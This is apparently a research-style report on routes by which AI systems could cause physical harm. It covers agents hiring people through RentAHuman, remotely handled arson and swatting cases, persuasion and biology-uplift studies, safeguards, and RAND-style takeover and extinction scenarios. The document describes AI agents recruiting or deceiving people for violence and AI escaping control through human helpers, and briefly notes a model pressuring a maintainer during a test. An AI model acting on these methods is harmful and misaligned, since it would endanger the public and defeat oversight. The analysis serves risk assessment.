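Even ChatGPT has too few users for a one-year trial to detect a 1% effect on suicide, but it has enough to detect a 10% effect. Suicide attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as suicides, so a trial that could count them would need only about 2 million users to detect a 10% difference. Focusing on people whose messages already show signs of suicidal planning would reduce the number further.

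Researchers would also need to link chat accounts to hospital and death records to find out which users were injured. Because chatbot companies have the conversations and health services have the injury records, the two would have to share data. This would require users' consent or very strong privacy protection, since the messages are highly personal.

With linked records, researchers could also study changes that have already happened. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on a single day, 13 February 2026, so researchers could compare hospital visits for self-harm or psychosis before and after that date among heavy users of GPT-4o, with light users as the comparison group. A lasting fall in visits among the heavy users would be good evidence that the model had been harming some of them. A brief rise would be harder to interpret, because losing a chatbot they were attached to might itself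 have distressed them.

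## Can software get other people to do the physical work?

People already do physical work, some of it criminal, for strangers who only send them messages and promise to pay. Men in London have set buildings on fire for handlers they never met, and a police officer in Kansas killed a man because of a false phone call. An AI agent can send messages, make calls and, if it has access to an account, pay people. There is no public evidence that an AI agent has yet, on its own initiative, got somebody to injure another person, but chatbots have encouraged people who were planning violence.

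Software can pay people, deceive them, or help those who already intend harm. These methods can overlap, since an agent could hire a courier and lie to him about the parcel. They need different safeguards because the people involved differ in what they know and intend. A hired arsonist knows he is committing a crime but may not know why someone wants it done. A deceived courier doesn't know there is a crime at all, and someone already planning a shooting doesn't have to be persuaded.

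### How an AI agent hires a person

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Agents connect to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking AI models to other software, or through an ordinary programming interface. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, a job then goes through four stages:

1. The agent posts the task, the place, the fee and the proof it wants.
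2. People apply, and the agent or its owner chooses one.
3. The worker does the job and sends back the proof, such as a photograph.
4. The agent or its owner approves the work, and the site releases the fee, which it has held in escrow until then.

In one early listing, an AI agent asked for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. A harmful delivery would also require only a person, an object, a place and a time. But Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can hire people only once a user has given it card details or a login. An agent's payments can therefore normally be traced to an account holder or a theft.

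Workers joined the site much faster than agents did. Just after the launch, the platform reported about 80 agents and 81,000 workers, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Financial Express later found 81 agents and 164,457 workers, or about 2,000 workers for every agent. By July the platform claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its writer had signed up himself, mostly out of curiosity.

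There was still little real use in October. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a job in Budapest that paid $70 for two hours of holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." An artist had posted the job to try out the site. Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, analysed 779 listings and found that 676 were labelled "human" and only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot. The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

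Those labels are not very reliable. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February and found that 99 had come through MCP or the programming interface. The site labelled all 99 "human". One account had posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation, although a person could have written a script to do this. The number of autonomous agents hiring people is therefore unknown, but it is probably small.

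Some workers also had trouble getting paid. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). In March an agent "hired" a man in Mexico to release a captured lobster into the sea. According to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, people supervised the agent throughout, and the man said he had received no money after two days' work, although the system showed a payment.

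Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six types, mostly fraud, such as opening accounts for someone else or impersonating a job applicant. Their counts by type add up to 35 listings, but they report 51 elsewhere, so the suspicious share was between 12% and 17%. None of the six types involved violence. The listing that came closest to physical danger asked someone to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person, a job that an abusive former partner could also post.

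### Saboteurs who never met their handlers

The evidence that strangers can hire people for dangerous work is much stronger when the employer is human. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old in London, set fire to a car and to the front doors of two houses. He knew the man who hired him only as "EL" or "EL Money". All three targets had links to Keir Starmer, the prime minister, but according to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), Lavrynovych neither knew nor cared that the car had once been Starmer's.

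EL contacted Lavrynovych on Telegram and sent him detailed instructions. He had to film each fire as proof, much as a worker on RentAHuman sends a photograph. Global News' *2 men sentenced to prison for arson* reports that he had already done smaller paid jobs for EL, such as blacking out car windscreens and putting up anti-Islam posters. During the third fire, members of Starmer's family were asleep upstairs, and one of them was struggling to breathe by the time the fire brigade arrived. Nobody was injured. Lavrynovych was sentenced to seven years in prison, and an acquaintance who had helped recruit someone and tried to collect the money was sentenced to two years. EL never sent the promised payment. Prosecutors have not charged EL, whose identity is still unknown.

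An arson attack on an east London warehouse on 20 March 2024 involved a longer chain of people. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, commissioned the attack because firms there sent goods to Ukraine. It used a Telegram account to deal with Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester. Earl recruited a contact in Croydon, who recruited a friend, who recruited two more men, one of whom found a driver. The Central Criminal Court accepted in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) that nobody below Earl knew the purpose of the fire until afterwards. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and burned within five metres of a block containing flats.

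The judge treated the fire as connected to terrorism for all of them, whatever they had known, and gave sentences of up to 23 years, according to Euromaidan Press' *Six Britons get up to 23 years for Russia’s Wagner Group arson*. The three men who drove out to set the fire got between eight and ten years.

German officials call such recruits "throwaway agents". *Ukrainian man sentenced in Germany over alleged Russian sabotage plot* (Simsek, 2026) reports that in August a Stuttgart court convicted one man of preparing parcel fires for Russian intelligence and acquitted two others. The conviction concerned parcels with GPS trackers, which would have looked ordinary to a courier.

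Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the handlers was an AI system. But EL contributed only messages and an unkept promise, and an AI agent could produce both. A state would still have to choose the targets and decide that the fires were worth the risk. A former head of counterterrorism at London's police says such plots often have "very senior sign-off". An agent would probably help mainly by recruiting people faster. If one person in 1,000 agreed to set a fire (an invented number), a handler who approached ten people a day would find a recruit after about 100 days on average, while software that approached 1,000 a day would find one in about a day.

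Every approach also risks a call to the police. If one person in 1,000 reports the offer, the chance of at least one report by the thousandth approach is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

for the patient handler and the fast software alike. Software makes recruitment quicker and cheaper, but not more discreet. That matters less to someone who is out of reach in another country and doesn't mind losing the recruit.

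### The Wichita swatting death

Swatting means making a false emergency call so that armed police rush to somebody's home. Two men quarrelled over an online game with a $1.50 bet on it, and one of them asked Tyler Barriss, in Los Angeles, to swat the other, who had supplied an old address in Wichita, Kansas. On 28 December 2017 Barriss phoned the authorities in Wichita, gave them that address, and claimed to have shot his father and to be holding the rest of his family hostage. Andrew Finch, 28, who lived there and had nothing to do with the quarrel, came to the door to see what was happening. An officer across the street thought Finch, who was unarmed, was reaching for a weapon and shot him dead.

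Barriss got 20 years in prison. He was able to cause a man's death from about 2,000 kilometres away using only his voice because the police he deceived were already armed and had to assume that the call might be genuine. The death also depended on the officer's decision to shoot, since police had gone to other swatting calls without shooting anyone.

Software can now supply the voice for swatting, in which a hoax call sends armed police to someone's home. Alan Filion, a California teenager, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2025 after making more than 375 hoax calls and threats. Vice's Motherboard had reported in 2023 that the swatting service later traced to him used a computer-generated voice. Simple speech software can do that, but a modern chatbot could also answer a dispatcher's questions, which a recorded message can't. This could make such calls far more common, though it would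 not make each armed response more likely to end in a death.

A hired worker can be deceived too. In February 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia, and he died soon afterwards. Both said that men had hired them to play pranks for a hidden-camera show. Prosecutors disputed this but later dropped the murder charges, and one of the women pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. If their account is true, this is the clearest known example of people killing someone while thinking they were doing a harmless paid job. However, the recruiters met the women in person and rehearsed the prank with them, which a software agent couldn't do by itself.

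Krook examines who is legally responsible in such cases. Someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent", and the guilt normally belongs to whoever used them. Software can't legally have a guilty mind, so if an AI agent went beyond a lawful instruction and hired people for separate, innocent-looking parts of a crime, there might be nobody who is guilty. Krook proposes making users and workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. This seems fair for a user who gives an agent a budget and no supervision, but it would be much harsher on a courier who sees only one parcel and one address.

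### What experiments on persuasion can and can't show

An agent that doesn't pay or lie could still try to talk someone into acting. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI, Oxford and other institutions found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

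The donations make this better evidence than most persuasion research, which usually asks people whether they have changed their minds. Giving money takes more commitment than reporting a new opinion. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants talk with 19 models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The same changes made the models' claims less accurate.

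The donation result shows that text from a machine can lead people to do something that costs them money, but it shows very little about violence. A donor gives a small sum to a cause that nearly everyone approves of, and can feel good about it afterwards. Someone asked to set a fire risks prison and has to overcome a lifelong aversion to hurting people. The threefold advantage doesn't directly apply to violence, because it measures how well AI overcomes indifference and stinginess, not conscience or fear.

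Two other experiments are a little closer to the question. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying increased dishonesty whether an AI or a person had written it, and telling participants which had written it made no difference. Advice to be honest had no effect. Because lying was profitable and did very little harm, the results are better evidence of how people respond to temptation than of whether they would be cruel.

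In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, about two-thirds of participants gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter in the room told them to. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, only about one in five continued to the strongest shock, and some gave weaker shocks than they claimed. Some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake, but the difference still suggests that authority weakens considerably with distance. People may therefore be less likely to obey software that can only send them messages.

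Models do sometimes apply pressure outside a laboratory, as one did in 2026 when, during a test, it pressured a real software maintainer.

Still, there is a fairly good reason to worry, because the average effect matters little if the software can search for the rare person who is easy to persuade. Lavrynovych was short of food, had a sick father in Ukraine and, in the judge's words, was "easily bought". Experiments on ordinary volunteers don't measure how well a chatbot would persuade someone like him.

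### Encouraging someone who already intends harm

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later assured him he could do it. Police arrested him on Christmas Day in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow. (Krook puts the arrest at Buckingham Palace, apparently by mistake.) Krook reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime.

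He adds that a human friend who said the same things could probably have been guilty as an accessory. English courts have held that even saying "oh goody" to a man who announces that he will kill his wife can be enough. But Chail was mentally ill and had the plan before he asked for approval, so his case is closer to those of users whose delusions chatbots confirmed than to recruitment.

A gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. The family of one of the dead has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him practical help in planning the attack, for example by answering questions about weapons and about when the campus would be busy. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources, did not encourage violence, and is not responsible for the crime.

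OpenAI's reply is fairly strong on whether the chatbot's answers made a difference. Students know when their own campus is busy, and gunmen planned such attacks long before chatbots existed. Even a complete transcript, though, would not show what the young man would have done with a search engine instead. The reply is weaker on what the company should have noticed. A librarian who got the same questions from him, one after another, might well have called someone.

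### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most feared kind of help is with biology, where one competent person could hurt many others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the only randomised trial of such help so far in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little experience tried tasks that stand in for the skills needed to work with viruses. Half of them, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

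Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the whole core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The groups also didn't differ significantly on any single task, although the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five. When the tasks were pooled, AI was estimated to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely.

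The uncertainty grows when a project needs several tasks to go right. If the same ratio applied to each of three independent tasks, the interval for the whole project would run from 0.74³ ≈ 0.4 to 2.62³ ≈ 18. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in the summer of 2025. It does not rule out a large relative increase among the few who were already nearly competent, who are the people who matter. The trial of AI help for hackers had much the same limitation.

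Participants also used models that are now old. Anthropic had already added protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make such weapons. It went further in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, concluding that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model does not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

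That statement doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-funded group with trained staff is a very different user from a beginner. But the statement rests on the developer's own tests and expert judgement, and nobody outside the company has published a laboratory trial with a 2026 model. Anthropic has some reason to exaggerate how capable its models are and some reason to play down how dangerous they are, so it's hard to say which way its judgement would be biased. It is prudent to assume that the 2025 result no longer offers reassurance about current models, though nothing equally rigorous has replaced it.

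### Refusal

A model's refusal is the only check that acts before anyone else is involved. It works best when a request is plainly harmful, and badly when each part of a plan looks innocent. An agent that books a courier one day and asks for a photograph of a house the next may have no more information about the purpose than the courier has. People can also train refusals out of models whose weights are public.

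A company can also close an account, but that protects nobody if the user carries on elsewhere. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada over messages about violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided that the messages did not indicate an imminent attack. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered a second account, and has since changed its rules to contact the police sooner. This will prevent some attacks, but it will also send officers to the homes of some people who were only writing fiction or venting, and the Wichita case shows that an unnecessary police visit can be dangerous.

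### Suspicion

The people who do the physical work can also stop. Petro Pochynok went along to the first of the Starmer fires without knowing what the job was. When he realised, he filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran off. In the Wagner case, Earl tried to recruit another man for an explosion in Mayfair. Both men said they did not want anyone to get hurt, but they kept planning until police arrested Earl.

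Pochynok's refusal did not save the car, because Lavrynovych had already lit it. A person can refuse a harmful task only if he recognises it in time, and a site that hides whether the client is a person or a program gives him little information to judge by. In October someone in Porto accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why. The task was almost certainly harmless, but it shows that a small fee can be enough for a worker to accept a task without insisting on a reason.

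A worker's suspicion is more useful if there is somewhere to report it. Counterterrorism police in London now warn the public about anonymous people who offer money online for crimes, and point out that recruits may end up unpaid and in prison. This is a good argument to use on people motivated by money, and both London cases support it. EL paid nothing for the car, and Wagner's contacts apparently refused to pay the full fee for the warehouse because the men had done the job clumsily.

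### Payment controls

Banks have to check who their customers are and report suspicious transfers, so an agent with an ordinary bank card is fairly easy to trace to its owner. Cryptocurrency weakens these checks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that agents can pay people on RentAHuman in stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The typical job in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample also paid only $25 per worker, far too little to stand out as suspicious.

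Serious crime seems to cost more than that. One of the warehouse arsonists said he was offered £20,000, and the figures for the Mayfair plan were between £20,000 and £30,000. Larger payments are easier to notice, but a handler who intends to cheat the recruit needs no money and leaves no payment to trace. Financial checks therefore can't catch cases where a promise alone was enough to persuade the recruit.

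### Screening of listings and orders

Marketplaces can check what their customers ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any listing that moves the conversation to a private messaging app, and these caught 51 suspicious listings with one false alarm. The rules would do worse on new listings, because they were tested on the same 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar had studied to write them, and because a careful criminal would soon learn to rephrase. Still, such filters are easy to add, and the platform apparently had none. Rules that check one listing at a time also miss a plan that an agent has split among several workers. To catch that, a site would have to look at all the jobs from one account together.

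In biology, the useful place to screen orders is at the supplier. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with lists of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. This check applies whether a person or a model designed the order, and whether or not the customer knows what it is for. Many companies already screen orders, but screening is voluntary in much of the world, so a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it.

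No comparable check is possible for most simple attacks. EL's instructions for the house fires called for materials from a hardware store, which has no reason to question an ordinary purchase.

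## Could these channels kill on a very large scale?

Nobody has shown a complete route by which a software-only system could kill millions of people, but parts of several routes look possible. Experts disagree widely about how hard the missing parts would be. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts mainly worry that people might use very powerful AI to make weapons or might lose control of it.

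Mass death and extinction are separate questions. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, while extinction would mean about 8 billion. Something that makes extinction nearly impossible may do little to prevent millions of deaths. Chin also complains that writers on AI risk rarely explain, step by step, how AI could progress from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat.

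### Why a body may be unnecessary

Presidents, generals and company directors mostly give orders, sign contracts and move money, while other people do the physical work. A person can run a business from home with a laptop. An AI system with the same skills and access presumably could too.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them, much as some crime bosses have run their empires from prison. It could also take control of robots by hacking them. The supplement adds that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

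Some of its examples have already happened. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and another model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, many users demanded it back, although the model had not been trying to win supporters. These examples show that software can get people to act, but going to a parade is easy and fun. The comparison with crime bosses is also weaker than it looks, because a new AI agent has no history with anyone. A boss in prison built his gang before his arrest, and its members know what happens to people who disobey him.

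Holden Karnofsky's 2022 version of the argument, which *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* examines, doesn't depend on AI being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could run hundreds of millions of copies, more workers than any company or army has. The copies could earn money, do research and hire people. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether anyone could manage so many new workers arriving within about a year, and whether they would be useful in most industries. It still describes Karnofsky's conclusion as plausible and suggests that a takeover wouldn't need so many copies.

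In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) respond to the objection that AI is just software. They argue that software already influences markets, transport and factories, so we learn little about what AI can affect by calling it software. Its effects depend on which decisions it informs and which actions it enables. To the objection that AI has no body, they reply that it can affect the world through networks, organisations and human operators as well as through a robot body. They cite experiments in which language models chose and used software tools, but add that these don't show that a model could run critical infrastructure reliably.

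This is a good reason to believe that software can cause physical harm, but a much weaker guide to how large the harm could be. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence for one step, such as a model's ability to use tools, is not evidence for a whole route to catastrophe.

### Why ability may not become power

Sceptics reply that an AI system could know how to do something without being able to do it. A system with a workable plan for a weapon, for example, would still need a supplier to accept its order. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the concern should be power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can build very capable systems without giving them much of it. They expect AI to spread slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations will want to see it succeed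 at safer tasks first.

Sienicki and Sienicki agree with part of this. They separate intelligence from autonomy, resources, authority and coordination with others, any of which can change how much a system affects. The same model has more influence when it can spend money and approve its own actions than when it only answers questions. A less intelligent system can also have a large effect if thousands of organisations rely on it. Limiting a system's permissions can therefore make it safer without making it less capable.

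Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about hospitals and banks, which have regulators and can be sued. It is less convincing about criminals or a government that is losing a war, since they might hand control to an AI system without waiting for proof that it is reliable. Ordinary companies may be impatient too. The agencies that warned against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants presumably thought some operators would be tempted to allow it.

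Physical work is also slow. Building a chemical plant takes steel, electricians and deliveries, and cells in a laboratory grow no faster when a computer designs the experiment. If planning takes up 20 weeks of a 100-week project, an AI system that plans instantly still leaves 80 weeks of work. During those weeks, every purchase and shipment leaves records, and every extra helper might call the police.

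Delay protects people best against plans that require building something large. Two of the most feared routes avoid much of that work, because nuclear weapons already exist and an infectious disease multiplies by itself. Delay also helps only if somebody uses the time to look for signs of trouble.

Finally, AI software runs in data centres, which depend on people for electricity, cooling, spare parts and maintenance. If enough people died, the power would fail and the AI system would stop. To keep running, it would need a way to replace its maintainers before harming them, probably with robots that don't yet exist in sufficient numbers.

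This dependence is a serious obstacle to extinction, but a much weaker one to mass death. A disease would keep spreading after the computers stopped. A human attacker might not care whether the software survived, and a system that caused a disaster by mistake would not have planned for the consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly point out that shutting down a system can prevent further harm but doesn't undo what people and other machines have already done with its output.

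### RAND's three extinction scenarios

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

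The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the capabilities and conclusions that the RAND report gives for each of the three scenarios it examines.

| Scenario | What the AI system would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | a part in launch decisions, a way to deceive the people who make them, or control of the weapons' computer systems | no plausible way to cause extinction |
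| Engineered pandemic | the ability to acquire, design, produce and spread pathogens, and then to reach isolated survivors | not possible to rule out |
| Deliberate global heating | the ability to organise chemical production on a huge scale and to hide it | a true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Humans are too widely scattered, and there are not enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. (As earlier sections described, codes and human crews also stand in the way of a launch, though a misinformed leader could still order one.)

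Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The pathogen would have to kill 99.99995% to leave fewer than 4,000. The team still judged that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Some communities would inevitably cut themselves off, and reaching them would be the main difficulty.

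For deliberate heating, the team considered industrial gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons could make the planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but it's an enormous amount to make in secret. A hidden industry producing 10 megatons a year would need 30 years to make 300.

RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

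- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

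These conclusions are much more reassuring about extinction than about mass death. The team deliberately studied only extinction, so a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not have counted. Some of the four requirements also don't apply to smaller disasters. A false warning could start a nuclear war even if no system aimed to kill people, and an attack that killed millions within a week would not require the software to survive afterwards.

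Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the report underestimates the risk. It says that an AI system that had already taken control from humans would not need exotic weapons, because past genocides show that whoever holds power over a population can kill it with simple technology. Nor would the system need to act quickly. This is a fair criticism of a study that considered only three methods, but it assumes that the system is already in control, which sceptics doubt. The people who ordered past genocides also relied on thousands of others to carry them out, so an AI system would need either many obedient people or many robots.

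Vermeer doesn't think his findings justify halting AI development. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases. These measures would help whether the threat came from an AI system, a government or an accident.

### Counting steps and counting routes

Part of the disagreement comes down to arithmetic. Suppose that a route to catastrophe has five steps: get money, recruit helpers, obtain materials, avoid discovery and carry out the attack. If each step has a 60% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing the route is

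0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

Sceptics tend to list every step that would have to succeed and multiply the probabilities, which gives a small result even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

People who are more worried tend to count routes. If there are five such routes and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.6⁵)⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Both calculations are correct, and they use the same 60%. The next table shows how the chance of at least one success changes with the number of steps and routes.

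| Steps in each route | 1 route | 5 routes | 20 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 33% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 3% | 11% |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 60% or knows how many routes there are. Someone who starts with a strong opinion can easily find a cell in the table that supports it.

It's also easy to skew the estimate without noticing. A sceptic could take "obtain materials", a step with a 60% chance of success, split it into "find a supplier" and "place the order", and give each a 60% chance. That would cut the combined chance to 36%, although the task would be no harder. Each half would need a chance of about 77% to keep the total at 60%. A worried person could make the estimate too high by counting an attack that uses paid helpers and the same attack with deceived helpers as two independent routes, when nearly all of their steps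 are the same.

### Shared obstacles and shared capabilities

Routes that share steps tend to fail together, just as two safeguards do when they rely on the same faulty screen. Suppose there are still five routes of five steps, with a 60% chance of success at each step, but all the routes share some steps.

| Steps common to all five routes | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
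| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 8% |

One shared step makes little difference here because it is no harder than the others. A very hard shared step matters much more because it limits the total probability. If every route requires an AI system to hide its activity for years, and the chance of that is 10%, the total can't exceed 10% even with a thousand routes. RAND's four requirements would limit the probability of extinction in the same way.

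Shared capabilities have the opposite effect. The 60% might be an average that reflects uncertainty about how capable future systems will be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is strong and succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that it is weak and succeeds only 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the chance of completing a single route is now

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 ≈ 0.30, or 30%.

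This is almost four times the earlier 8%. A system that has completed four steps is probably a strong one, so its chance of completing the fifth is much better than 60%. Sceptics who multiply average chances along a route can therefore badly underestimate its chance of success. With five routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%.

The result also depends heavily on the chance of success at each step. With five independent routes, raising that chance from 60% to 80% increases the overall chance from 33% to 86%, while lowering it to 40% reduces the overall chance to 5%. Better evidence about individual steps would therefore help more than longer lists of steps or routes. The evidence is uneven so far. Models quickly got better at breaking into simulated networks, but the trial of AI help for laboratory novices was inconclusive, and nobody knows how well an AI agent could recruit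 people for violence.

Some disasters don't fit this scheme. Chin distinguishes linear routes, in which one step leads to the next, from cases where small failures interact in a closely connected system. For example, a minor disruption to a global supply chain could set off shortages in several places, and each shortage could make the others worse. Such a disaster might involve no plan and no list of steps, so multiplying the chances of each step could miss the danger completely.

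The scheme also treats the routes as separate attempts. RAND notes that an attacker could combine methods, using one to kill people who survived another. But a failed attempt would probably alert people and make the next one harder.

### What 272 experts estimated

Expert surveys are one source of numerical estimates for such risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

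One of the 24 risks was that AI systems will have dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons development, hacking and spreading copies of themselves. It covered harm from malicious users, AI systems with the wrong goals and malfunctions. On average, experts gave a 21.5% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. For another of the risks, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the two estimates were 21.0% and 12%.

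The 21.5% covers any outcome the survey counted as catastrophic, which means one that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A large enough wave of computer fraud would qualify even if it injured nobody. The chance of more than a million deaths must be lower than 21.5% unless every catastrophe the experts had in mind involved that many deaths, but the published averages don't show how much lower.

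Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some participants volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried than their colleagues. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so some risks received as few as 34 ratings.

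Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But at least one defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people, so the gap is partly due to a difference in the question asked. Forecasters in one tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%.

The average also hides disagreement, which was greatest over the most extreme outcomes. If three-quarters of the experts had said 9% and the rest 59%, the average would still be 21.5%. The study's 95% confidence interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate their estimates are.

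Nor is it safe to combine the estimates. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85, or 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts did not estimate a combined chance. Some of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count the same route twice.

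The survey is more useful for showing which risks specialists take most seriously than for forecasting. Its comparison of the two scenarios suggests they think modest precautions could nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities. Even this is uncertain, because the survey described the precautions in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

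## How does harm through words compare with harm through machines?

Families and reporters have linked chatbots' words to a few dozen deaths at most, and no court is known to have ruled that a chatbot caused one. Nobody has publicly linked a death to an AI system that broke into a machine. But these counts are a weak basis for comparison, because a machine can kill many people at once, and it is hard to establish whether a conversation caused a death that followed it.

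### The six channels side by side

The table includes deaths in which AI had no part, because they show what harm each channel can cause. Detection means the chance that somebody notices the software's part in an injury. The worst cases are rough judgements.

| Channel | Deaths so far | Plausible worst case | People reachable at once | Delay before injury | Chance of detection | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
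| The device's own screen, speaker and battery | none in the cases described; seizures well documented | mass seizures, with a few deaths | millions of viewers, few of them sensitive | seconds for light, hours for heat | high, since anyone can measure the images | flash limits and filters |
| Machines reached over a network | none reported | thousands, from a toxic leak | people near the machine | seconds to hours | high for the event, low for AI's part | interlocks |
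| Interrupted services | one confirmed contribution, plus a statistical rise at attacked hospitals; no known link to AI | thousands, from a long regional outage | everyone who relies on the service | minutes to months | high for the outage, low for each death | backups and manual working |
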